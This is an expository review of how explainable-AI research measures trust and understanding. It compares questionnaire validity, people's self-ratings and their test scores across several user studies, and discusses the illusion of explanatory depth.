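Hoffman and colleagues checked in two ways whether their scale was valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. In one, 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers rated each of nine draft items as essential, useful or unnecessary. Each item's score was 2*s* − 1, where *s* is the share of raters who called it essential or useful, so an item scores 1 if everyone supports it and 0 if half do. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates, equivalent to about 80% and 72% support. Hoffman and colleagues considered this agreement reasonably high, although 0.43 is below the threshold of 0.50 that the paper cites. They dropped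 an item about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing.

They then had eight students and junior researchers rate good and bad explanations of things like how cruise control works. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, a large difference but short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* < .08). The published numbers also contain mistakes. Eight items with a maximum of five points each can't add up to more than 40, and the test statistic of 0.455 doesn't match the *p*-value. (A statistic of 4.55 would, so the decimal point may be in the wrong place.)

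The evidence on consistency is also unclear. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71, but eight items with that correlation should give an alpha of about 0.95. These figures appear alongside the 35 raters' judgements. If the figures were calculated from those judgements, they show that experts who considered one item essential tended to say the same of others, but not that users answer the items consistently.

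Psychometric validation usually requires much more. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) describe a validated questionnaire as one that researchers have scrutinised for objectivity, reliability and validity. Their validation study had 1,485 participants, compared with 200 in the trial of the predictability scale. By that standard, the statement in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* is fair. Hoffman's group comes close to agreeing in a later paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), where they describe their own evaluations as small-scale and say further psychometric research would be valuable.

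*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* still used five of the seven items in the later version of the scale and analysed them separately. It left out the items on how to use the system and how accurate the system is, because participants couldn't judge either. This approach is sensible when it is unclear what the scale's total means.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

The Jian scale, published in 2000, is the most common trust questionnaire in AI research, although Jian and colleagues designed it for automation in general. It has seven positive items and five negative ones. In the original data, people who agreed with the positive items tended to disagree with the negative ones, so Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as two ends of a single dimension. Some researchers therefore reverse the scores on the negative items and average all 12, while others calculate separate scores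 for trust and distrust.

Suppose the person at the desk is confident that the robot will deliver parcels but suspects that its camera is recording the offices. On a scale from 1 to 7, this person might answer 6 to all seven positive items and all five negative ones. Reversing the negative answers turns them into 2s, so the average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12, or about 4.3. A colleague with no opinion who answers 4 to everything gets 4.0. The two averages are almost the same, but separate scores for the positive and negative items show that the first person has strong and mixed feelings about the robot.

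The study by Scharowski and colleagues supports scoring trust and distrust separately. Participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and filled in the Jian scale. A model with a single dimension fitted their answers poorly, while one that separated trust from distrust fitted acceptably. Because the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, part of the split may come from how people respond to negative statements. The distinction is still useful for studying explanations, since a good explanation of a bad plan should make people actively distrust the plan.

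Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the trust questionnaires they use, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Such changes can affect people's answers, but researchers rarely check the new version. Hoffman and colleagues also criticize the Jian scale because they think four of its items cover much the same thing and it's unclear what it would mean for a machine to have integrity.

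The trust scale in "Metrics for Explainable AI" combines items from several older scales, most of them from one developed for people learning to use cruise control. The paper reports that the older scales were reliable, but a selection of their items still needs its own test. Other researchers later tested the new scale and found good psychometric quality after removing one item.

The scale's items also make its scores harder to interpret. One is that the tool works very quickly, and another is that its outputs are very predictable. An explanation could raise the score by making the agent seem more predictable, without making anyone more willing to depend on it.

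### Timing, robots and single questions

The System Causability Scale is meant to measure the quality of explanations, including how well they help people grasp causes. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, by Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, the scale's topics include whether people could understand the explanation, whether they could adjust its level of detail, and whether it arrived in time. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that the scale combines the quality of the explanation with the user's satisfaction. Neither paper cites a validation of the scale.

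Wachowiak and colleagues add that many existing questionnaires were designed for software that classifies medical images or makes loan decisions. A robot also has to get people's attention without interrupting them rudely, and it can point or flash lights while it explains. If the office robot blocked the corridor whenever it explained its route, people might still give the explanation full marks for clarity and detail.

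Many studies ask one question per topic instead of using multi-item scales. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people answered questions such as whether an explanation was understandable, on four points from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". According to Schuff and colleagues, researchers can't estimate how closely a single question tracks the concept because they have no other items to compare it with. Some people may take "understandable" to mean that the sentences were clear, and others that the decision made sense.

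*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compares a single question about trust with two validated questionnaires in a simulated COVID-19 triage task and finds all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. A single question may therefore be enough to show that trust fell after an error, but not whether people became less confident, more suspicious or both.

### A survey of explainability and what it picked up

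Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, built a longer survey and compared its results with participants' performance. The 286 participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them, such as what someone would probably prefer. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was right on 9 of the 14 main questions. Seven groups each saw a different type of explanation, which the researchers had written to look like the output of real methods, and an eighth group saw none.

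Afterwards, participants completed the Jian trust scale and a new 30-item survey. In the survey, they rated whether they understood the agent's reasoning (transparency), found the explanations useful (usability) and could apply the agent's reasoning to new problems (simulatability). They rated each item from 1 to 7, so the total could range from 30 to 210.

| Type of explanation | Average survey score | Average trust score |
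|---|---|---|
| What would have to change for the agent to give its second choice | 177 | 64.7 |
| Three similar cases with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| A relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| The share of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| A decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| A probability for each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

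People rated probabilities significantly lower than every other type of explanation. Only counterfactual explanations scored significantly higher than no explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, the number of questions they got right, the time they took or how often they followed the agent's advice. A designer using only the survey would choose counterfactuals over probabilities, but there was no clear sign that this choice helped people answer the questions.

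The group without explanations averaged about 5.3 points per item, well above the neutral 4, even though many items refer to "the explanations" and this group had not seen any. These participants may have been rating the agent's suggestions, or how easy they found the questions. Either way, the survey must measure something besides the quality of explanations.

Survey scores had a correlation of 0.56 with trust and 0.15 with accuracy. Silva and colleagues treat the correlation with trust as support for the survey's validity, but the support is fairly weak. Participants filled in both questionnaires about the same agent in one sitting, so liking the agent could have raised both scores. Accuracy here means answering questions correctly with the agent's help, which people can do without understanding the agent. They also state that explainability significantly improves performance, but a correlation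 can't show this, and no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy.

Silva and colleagues also used the answers to choose a shorter set of 14 items, with alphas of 0.81 to 0.83 for its three parts. Because they chose the items and calculated the alphas from the same participants' answers, the short version needs to be tested on new people. They leave validating both versions to future work.

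### A planning study that relies on ratings

Some studies of explainable planning base their main conclusions on single ratings. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, wanted a robot to explain why it took one action instead of another. Their explanations draw on three ideas, which they illustrate with a robot on a small grid map:

- Selectiveness: explain only the critical squares, where the choice of action matters. On one square, the expected distance to the destination is about 5.7 moves if the robot goes east and 9.7 if it goes south, so the square is critical.
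- Responsibility: say how the action affects the outcome, as in "because it leads to the shortest route".
- Constrictiveness: say how many options the action leaves open. Going east leaves four choices at later critical squares and going south leaves two, so the robot says that going east gives "the most flexible future route".

In the experiment, 100 people saw three larger maps. Each map had an optimal route and seven conditions, ranging from no explanation to one that combined all three ideas. On five-point scales, people rated how well they understood the information in the explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. They also chose which explanations they preferred, and the researchers recorded how long they took.

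People said they understood an action better when the robot gave a reason for it. Mentioning the shortest route also increased trust, while mentioning flexibility hardly did. Explaining only the critical squares saved time but lowered the ratings, and people preferred a full list of moves by 57.7% to 26.3%.

The paper is inconsistent about the explanation that combined all three ideas. According to the detailed results, it did not produce the increase in understanding that the researchers expected, but according to the summary below them, contrastive explanations increase understanding overall. The statistical tests also treat the 2,100 ratings (100 people × 3 maps × 7 conditions) as independent, even though each person gave 21 of them. The differences in rated understanding and trust are probably large enough to remain in an analysis that accounts for this, but the difference in time is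 much less certain.

These results can help someone decide how a robot should word its explanations, because they show that people like to hear a reason and dislike having moves left out, even when the missing moves make no difference. Participants rated only the information in front of them, so the results don't show that anyone understood the robot's policy. A participant can easily understand "We move east at grid 10" without knowing what the robot will do elsewhere. Chen and colleagues could have tested understanding of the policy by showing participants a fourth map and asking for the robot's route.

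### Why ask people at all?

Researchers sometimes want to know about people's feelings and attitudes, and the most direct way to find out is to ask. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests that the most powerful way to evaluate a system may be to see how easily people can be persuaded to adopt it. The developers of early medical diagnosis programs added explanations after finding that doctors would not accept a program's conclusions on faith. An accurate explanation does little good if people find it so tedious that they stop using the agent. Satisfaction and willingness to use a system are therefore outcomes in their own right, although what people say they would use can differ from what they use.

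Behaviour can also be a poor guide to attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues argue that studies that measure only reliance do not measure trust. The person at the desk may rely on the robot every day because the building has no other delivery service, but still worry each time that the parcel will go missing. Researchers could look for signs of worry in people's faces, but Wachowiak and colleagues note that these signs are much harder to interpret than answers to a question.

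Questionnaires can also show what kind of explanation a person wants. Hoffman and colleagues offer a checklist of reasons for requesting an explanation, such as being surprised by what the AI did, wanting to know what it will do next, and wanting to check one's own understanding. Two people who make the same wrong prediction about the robot might select different reasons.

Self-report is especially informative when it disagrees with a test. Schuff and colleagues describe students in active classes who learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. Test scores alone would not have revealed that feeling, which could put students off a better way of teaching. Similarly, an explanation that makes people work out the robot's costs for themselves might improve their predictions but leave them feeling confused, and a designer would want to know both.

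When researchers ask also affects what they learn. Most studies measure trust once, at the end, but Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring it repeatedly, for instance after individual explanations. If the office robot made nine good deliveries and then lost a parcel, researchers could not tell from a single low rating at the end whether trust had been low all along or had dropped after the loss. They could tell if they asked after every delivery, but this would mean more work for the participants.

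## Do people who say they understand score better on tests?

Researchers can use ratings in place of a test only if the ratings predict how people would have done on it. That involves three questions, which researchers often merge:

- Are the answers that people feel confident about more often right?
- Do people who feel confident score higher than people who don't?
- Do explanations that people rate highly lead to higher scores than explanations they rate poorly?

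The answers can differ even within one set of data. Suppose Ana and Ben each predict the office robot's route on ten maps and say whether they are sure of each prediction, with these invented results:

| | When sure | When unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 right out of 8 | 0 right out of 2 | 5 out of 10 |
| Ben | 2 right out of 2 | 5 right out of 8 | 7 out of 10 |
| Both | 7 right out of 10 | 5 right out of 10 | 12 out of 20 |

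Ana and Ben both did better when they were sure, but Ana was sure four times as often as Ben and scored lower overall. The first question matters to someone deciding whether to double-check a single prediction, the second to a manager deciding who can supervise the robot without more training, and the third to a designer choosing between two explanations.

Towers and colleagues published data on all three in October 2025. In their study, 100 people tried to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time. They worked from four types of explanation: a video of similar play, a summary of the agent's expected rewards, a sentence describing its next action, and a heatmap of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action.

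### Are confident answers more often right?

Participants rated their confidence in each of their 16 answers on a five-point scale. Few used the ends of the scale, so the table combines "very unconfident" with "unconfident" and "very confident" with "confident". It shows how often the answers were right, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
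| Video | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
| Expected rewards | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
| Next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
| Heatmap | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

With the video, the best of the four explanations, people were right somewhat more often when they felt more confident. Confident answers were right 57% of the time and the rest 46%. That gap is about two standard errors if the answers are treated as independent, though they weren't quite, because each person gave four. The one exception on the full confidence scale is "very unconfident", where four out of five answers were right, but five answers are too few to draw a conclusion from.

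With the other explanations, confidence predicted accuracy weakly or not at all. Towers and colleagues write that accuracy fell as confidence rose when people saw the next action, but that decline comes mostly from the ends of the scale, with 9 answers at the bottom and 48 at the top. At the three middle levels, accuracy was between 28.6% and 29.7%.

Combining the answers for all four explanations would hide this difference. The video made people both more confident and more accurate, so in the combined data 38% of confident answers were right, compared with 33% of neutral ones and 29% of unconfident ones. Excluding the video, the figures are 29%, 29% and 28%.

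Confidence might track accuracy only for the video because people were mostly guessing otherwise. When people guess, they can't be more confident in the guesses that will turn out to be right. A test on which they score close to chance therefore can't show whether their confidence would be informative if they knew something. An earlier experiment, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), had the same problem. Fifty people looked at heatmaps for an image classifier and judged which of two concepts had mattered more to it. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

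Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study were still too confident when they had the heatmap. They were right no more often than a random guesser, yet they felt confident about 188 of their 400 answers, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. We can't calculate exactly how overconfident they were, because "confident" doesn't stand for any particular percentage.

Hase and Bansal asked people to rate each explanation, rather than their own answer, from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model had made its decision. Participants also predicted what the model would do if the researchers changed the case. The ratings did not reliably indicate whether these predictions were right. A rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for movie reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes.

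Hase and Bansal point out that they have not shown that ratings and prediction accuracy are unrelated. An effect of five points per step would make ratings quite useful, since it would add up to 20 points between a rating of 2 and a rating of 6. Their data can't clearly rule out an effect of that size, and they also can't rule out that higher ratings go with slightly worse predictions.

### Trust in plans written by a language model

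The same question arises when people decide whether to trust a plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people plans for six everyday tasks, written by an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a fairly weak language model by today's standards. Experts had judged three of the plans sound and three faulty. In the faulty plan for exchanging currency, for instance, the agent had put two transactions into one step but could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. People answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

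Some participants could edit the plans first. The 127 who could not edit them rejected only about 13% of the faulty plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so their *d′*, which measures how well they told the two apart, was zero.

The next table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the way the agent carried it out.

| Task | Experts' view of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Agent got the task right |
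|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

The experts' view was an odd standard for a question about outcomes. The agent usually paid the bill correctly despite its faulty plan, but the researchers counted trusting that plan as a mistake. They counted trusting the plan for the trip to Japan as correct because the plan was sound, even though the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Their conclusion holds by either standard, though, because trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

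Across all participants and tasks, the quality of a plan correlated only weakly with people's confidence in it (0.137) and their trust in it (0.056), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper also reports a much higher correlation, 0.723, between a plan's quality and whether people's trust in it was justified. A high correlation of this kind is almost automatic when people trust every plan, because their trust is then justified whenever the plan is good.

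These results fit the delivery-robot experiment, in which people were about equally confident whether or not the proposed route suited them. In both cases, people's confidence would have been little help in deciding which plans to check.

### Do confident people score higher?

Towers and colleagues report that participants' average confidence was only very weakly correlated with their accuracy. However, the test did not distinguish well between people of different ability, which weakens this evidence, because even a perfect measure of understanding could not have predicted score differences due to luck. Scores ranged from 1 to 9 right answers out of 16. If all 100 people had been equally able, luck alone would typically have produced a range of about 1 to 10.

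People who spent longer on the questions did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.325, so the differences between people were not all luck. But testing whether confident people understand more requires many more than 16 questions per person, and they must be questions that people can answer with the help of the explanation.

Self-ratings can't distinguish people who understand from people who don't when nearly everyone claims to understand. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), a study of heatmaps, participants read instructions, answered comprehension questions and worked through two examples. Afterwards, 96% of them agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the heatmaps to evaluate a classifier. Participants then had to predict which images the classifier would get right, and they were wrong 37% to 40% of the time, compared with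 the 50% expected from random guessing.

*Plan-Then-Execute* offers some indirect evidence about individuals. People who reported more experience with language models trusted the agent more (correlations of 0.31 to 0.41 on four trust scales) but were no better at judging its plans (0.053). People who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had done the task correctly (−0.195). Reporting experience is different from claiming to understand this particular agent, but a manager might well use either to decide who should supervise it.

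The longer questionnaires by Silva and colleagues and by Schuff and colleagues were weakly and positively related to people's scores. A weak relation may be enough to detect a difference between large groups, but it is of very little use for predicting one person's score. Silva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15, so their survey accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy (0.15² ≈ 0.02).

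The timing of the self-rating can also affect the result. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) had people without technical training play private lenders. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower, such as a poor credit history, raised or lowered the estimate from the average. The researchers then tested participants on how the AI worked in general. They ran the study first with 40 people in moderated sessions and then with 107 online.

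People felt they understood less after the researchers had examined their understanding. Psychologists had already found the same effect with bicycles and other everyday devices, and call it the illusion of explanatory depth. A person's ratings before and after a test are therefore different measurements, and the second may match the score better simply because the person has learned from the test what they don't know. Towers and colleagues asked for overall ratings after the goal questions, which should have given people a chance to notice their difficulties. Many studies ask for ratings without giving a test.

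### Do better-rated explanations produce higher scores?

Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study answered four questions about the goal for each explanation. They then rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the goal, how easy the goal had been to identify, and how confident they were overall. The average ratings are out of five.

| Explanation | Right answers | Understanding | Ease | Confidence |
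|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.48 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 | 2.94 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 | 3.25 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.98 |

People gave the second most effective explanation the lowest rating on all three questions. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as helpful as the video, although their scores with it were close to what guessing would produce. Even when people rated the sentence and the video the same, they scored more than 20 points higher with the video.

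To compare the two orders, let *d* be the difference between an explanation's rank by accuracy and its rank by rated understanding. From top to bottom, the differences are 0, 2, 1 and 1. The rank correlation for *n* explanations is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 6 / (4 × 15) = 0.4.

This correlation is positive, but four explanations are far too few to draw a conclusion from. A random ordering of the four would agree with the accuracy ranking at least this well 37.5% of the time (9 of the 24 possible orders). A rank correlation of 0.4 would need about 25 explanations to be statistically significant.

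The ranking by accuracy is also uncertain. The expected rewards ranked second largely because their minus signs revealed one of the four goals. On the other three, people who saw the expected rewards answered correctly about 30% of the time. If the expected rewards and the next action swapped ranks, the rank correlation would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports can't determine whether an explanation is effective, but a designer who used only the ratings would have picked the best of their four explanations. Even so, relying on ratings would be unwise, because the sentence about the next action would have looked nearly as good as the video.

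They also list what they would change about the study:

- Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, so the descriptions should be clearer.
- Four questions per explanation were too few. They suggest five or six, or else ten to twelve questions on each of only three explanations.
- The survey checked at the start that people understood it, but didn't check later whether they were still paying attention.
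- The agents sometimes made moves that didn't serve their own goals, which would make those goals harder to recognise.

All of these could make scores depend more on chance or confusion, which would weaken any relation between scores and ratings. A better version of the study might find a stronger relation.

### Do the two related studies agree?

Towers and colleagues write that in their study and two earlier studies of reinforcement-learning agents, people did poorly despite high confidence, and self-reports had little or no correlation with accuracy. The two earlier papers only partly support this.

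*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which participants judged an agent's priorities, such as whether a simulated car put speed ahead of staying in the right-hand lane. Some participants saw bars that divided the agent's expected reward by source, some saw videos of moments when the agent's choice made a large difference, and some saw both. A baseline group saw videos of ordinary moments.

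In the driving experiment, which had 127 participants, the bars significantly improved people's answers, but confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In a second experiment, 159 people judged Pac-Man agents. The baseline group scored lowest and gave the lowest ratings, averaging 4.93 out of 7, compared with 5.34 to 5.39 in the other groups. People who saw only the videos of important moments scored significantly lower than people who saw the bars, but gave about the same ratings.

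The other study, *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), used altered pictures of a Pac-Man game as explanations, showing situations in which the agent would have made a different move. The 81 participants chose the objects in the game that mattered most to the strategy of each of three agents, and scored one point for each agent they got right.

| What people saw | Average score out of 3 | Average satisfaction out of 5 |
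|---|---|---|
| No altered pictures | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| Pictures made with an older method | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| Pictures made with the new method | 1.65 | Not higher than in either other group |

This is a clearer conflict, because the people who saw no pictures scored lowest but were significantly more satisfied than those who saw the older pictures. They were probably also more satisfied than those who saw the new pictures, who scored best. A one-sided test of whether the new pictures increased satisfaction compared with no pictures gave a *p*-value of .996, and a value so close to 1 means that the difference went strongly in the opposite direction.

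Neither paper reports a correlation between ratings and scores, whether for single answers or for individual people. Huber and colleagues measured satisfaction but not confidence, so their study can't show that people were overconfident. Septon and colleagues collected a confidence rating for each answer but compared only group averages. The two studies support the narrower conclusion that an explanation can help people understand an agent without making them feel more satisfied or confident.

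People's confidence can change even when their judgment barely does. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who could edit the agent's plans became significantly less confident in them, but people's trust was justified about half the time in every group. In the trial with GPT-4, explanations made people much more confident but barely improved their accuracy.

### Earlier evidence from classifiers

Hase and Bansal's experiments allow the same comparison for explanations of a classifier. For predictions about income, people's ratings and their improvement in accuracy were:

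| Explanation | Average rating out of 7 | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: the weight of each important feature | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| All four methods combined | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Anchor: a rule that usually fixes the decision | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Changes, one by one, that would reverse the decision | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| A similar, typical case | 4.20 | +1.7 |

The explanation people rated highest, LIME, was also the only one that clearly improved their predictions (the 95% interval runs from about +2 to +20 points). But people rated the combination of all four methods second, although it hardly helped them. They may like getting more information whether or not they can use it.

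The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.3. For explanations of movie reviews it is 0.4, the same as in the Ms. Pac-Man study. None of the three correlations is strong evidence on its own, and the changes in accuracy used to calculate them are uncertain. But all three are positive, which is some reason to think ratings contain a little information about which explanations help.

Kares and colleagues compared ratings and tests with formal properties of the explanations that a computer can calculate. Each of their 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw one of three kinds of heatmap for an image classifier. Grad-CAM colours broad regions, Guided Backpropagation highlights edges, and LIME separates whole segments. For each of 12 image classes, participants estimated how often the classifier was right and then judged six individual images.

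| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Calculated properties on which it was best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People who saw Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than both other groups, and judged single images significantly better than the LIME group. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. Guided Backpropagation did best on the calculated properties, so each evaluation method would lead to a different conclusion about which heatmap to use.

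Ratings and test results conflict only mildly in this case. The three heatmaps ranked in the same order on average satisfaction as on the test, though the gaps in satisfaction are small enough to be chance. The test differences were also small, at about three points in both people's estimates and their error rates, so a larger difference might still show up in the ratings.

The calculated properties were a worse guide. One of them measures how much a heatmap changes when the picture changes slightly, and Kares and colleagues expected more stable heatmaps to be easier to learn from. But with Grad-CAM and LIME, people's estimates were better for the less stable heatmaps. The share of the heatmap that fell on the object itself came closest to tracking people's estimates, but only for two of the three kinds of heatmap.

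### When ratings and tests agree

Several of these studies found at least some agreement between self-reports and test scores. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the video ranked first on both measures, and LIME ranked first on both for predictions about income. In the second experiment by Septon and colleagues, the lowest-scoring group also gave the lowest ratings. Ratings agreed with scores in MiniGrid, and confidence agreed with accuracy in the delivery-robot experiment.

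The best explanation helped a lot in most of these cases, so people may notice when an explanation helps a lot but not when it helps a little. Huber and colleagues' result doesn't fit this, because the new pictures doubled people's scores without making them more satisfied. However, some participants complained of visual glitches in the altered pictures, which may have lowered their satisfaction.

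Researchers disagree about how to summarise the evidence. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of research on heatmaps, warns that people can rate one method above another but perform worse with it. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) instead treats it as established that people judge an explanation more useful if it makes a model easier to predict. It therefore has a second model make the predictions and uses the result to estimate how useful people would find an explanation.

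Both papers take these points from earlier research, and both could be right. If better-rated explanations tend to produce somewhat higher test scores, ratings and scores would correlate positively across many explanations, but in any given pair, the better-rated explanation could still produce lower scores. A designer usually chooses between only two or three explanations, so for that choice the exceptions matter more than the overall tendency.

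Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 studies in which people evaluated explanations. They found that explanations had positive effects on perceived understanding but mixed effects on tested understanding. This could be because explanations often make people feel that they understand a system when they don't.

However, the survey lists 22 studies that measured perceived understanding and 25 that measured tested understanding, and only nine are in both lists. Most of the contrast is therefore between studies with different explanations, systems and participants. Only those nine could show whether the same explanation made the same people feel they understood more without improving their answers.

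## Why do self-ratings and test scores come apart?

People's ratings of their own understanding can be too high, and they can also fail to show where that understanding is better or worse. Suppose someone studies how the office robot behaves in three buildings. They expect to predict 7, 8 and 9 of the ten routes in each building correctly, but they get 4, 5 and 6. Each estimate is three routes too high, but the estimates put the buildings in the right order. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, a study of reading, calls the match in level "absolute accuracy" and the match in order "relative accuracy".

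Anything that raises every self-rating by the same amount makes absolute accuracy worse but doesn't change the correlation between ratings and test scores. Most of the proposed causes therefore explain poor absolute accuracy much better than weak correlation, or the reverse.

### Trying to explain a zip

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

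1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

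People rated their understanding of how mechanisms work lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The difference suggests that a general habit of rating oneself highly doesn't fully explain the overestimation. People find out whether they know a capital as soon as they try to name it, but they can use a zip for decades without having to explain how it works.

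People tend to overestimate their understanding of how things work, such as a zip, more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities. An agent's policy is more like the zip. Someone who watches a robot go down the same corridor every morning can feel that its behaviour is familiar without ever having to work out what it would do on another floor. Chromik and colleagues found the same pattern with explanations of AI, as participants felt they understood a loan-risk AI less after a test.

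Seeing an explanation may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people who watch an explanation are particularly likely to overestimate how much they understand, because they assume that if they can follow what happens, they know the mechanism behind it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up. If so, participants who rate their understanding with an explanation on the screen might count its contents as their own knowledge, and their ratings would then be too high for a test they take without it.

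The illusion explains overconfidence well, but it explains weak correlations between self-ratings and test scores only if some people have it much more than others, or if it pushes nearly everyone's self-rating to the top of the scale. Ratings seem to have bunched at the top in the study by Kares and colleagues, where nearly everyone claimed to understand the heatmaps.

### How well do readers judge their own comprehension?

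Psychologists have studied relative accuracy for decades by asking people about texts they have just read. In a typical experiment, as *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes it, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. For every participant, the researchers calculate how well the ratings match the scores, usually with a statistic called gamma:

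gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Here *C* is the number of pairs of texts in which the higher-rated text also has the higher score, and *D* is the number in which the higher-rated text has the lower score. Tied pairs don't count. Gamma is 1 if the ratings put the texts in the right order and 0 if they are no better than guessing.

Adults in one such experiment had an average gamma of 0.27, which is equivalent to the higher-rated text having the higher score in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was lower in a larger, more recent analysis. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 115 studies with 15,889 participants, Yang Chunliang, Luo Liang and colleagues at Beijing Normal University found an average correlation of 0.178 when researchers did nothing to improve readers' judgements.

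Readers can judge their comprehension much more accurately if they first try to recall the text after a delay. When adults listed keywords for each text some time after reading it and then rated their comprehension, gamma rose from 0.27 to about 0.70. Among sixth-graders it was about 0.40, compared with zero or less in earlier studies of children. Delayed recall probably helps people notice which texts they have forgotten, whereas everything still seems clear just after reading. Studies of explanations usually ask for ratings without delayed recall.

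Two further findings suggest that agents could be even harder to judge than texts. *Conceptual overlap among texts impedes comprehension monitoring* (2023) found that people judged their understanding significantly less accurately when the texts covered similar ideas. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study faced a similar overlap, because they judged four explanations of the same four agents. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, a meta-analysis of memory experiments with 2,406 participants, found that better learners were slightly worse at telling which items they would remember, since they also remembered items they had expected to forget. If people who learn an agent's policy well also underestimate what they know, their ratings will be too close to those of people who learned little.

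### Inventing what an explanation leaves out

A person can read an explanation correctly and still get the system wrong by drawing conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, investigated this with an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, who looked at three explanations of one applicant's score:

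- A chart of how much each factor, such as the share of payments made on time, had raised or lowered the score.
- The smallest set of changes that would give the applicant a passing score.
- Curves showing how the score would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the interviewees had to say which factors mattered most, whether a certain factor had helped or hurt, what would happen if that factor increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions.

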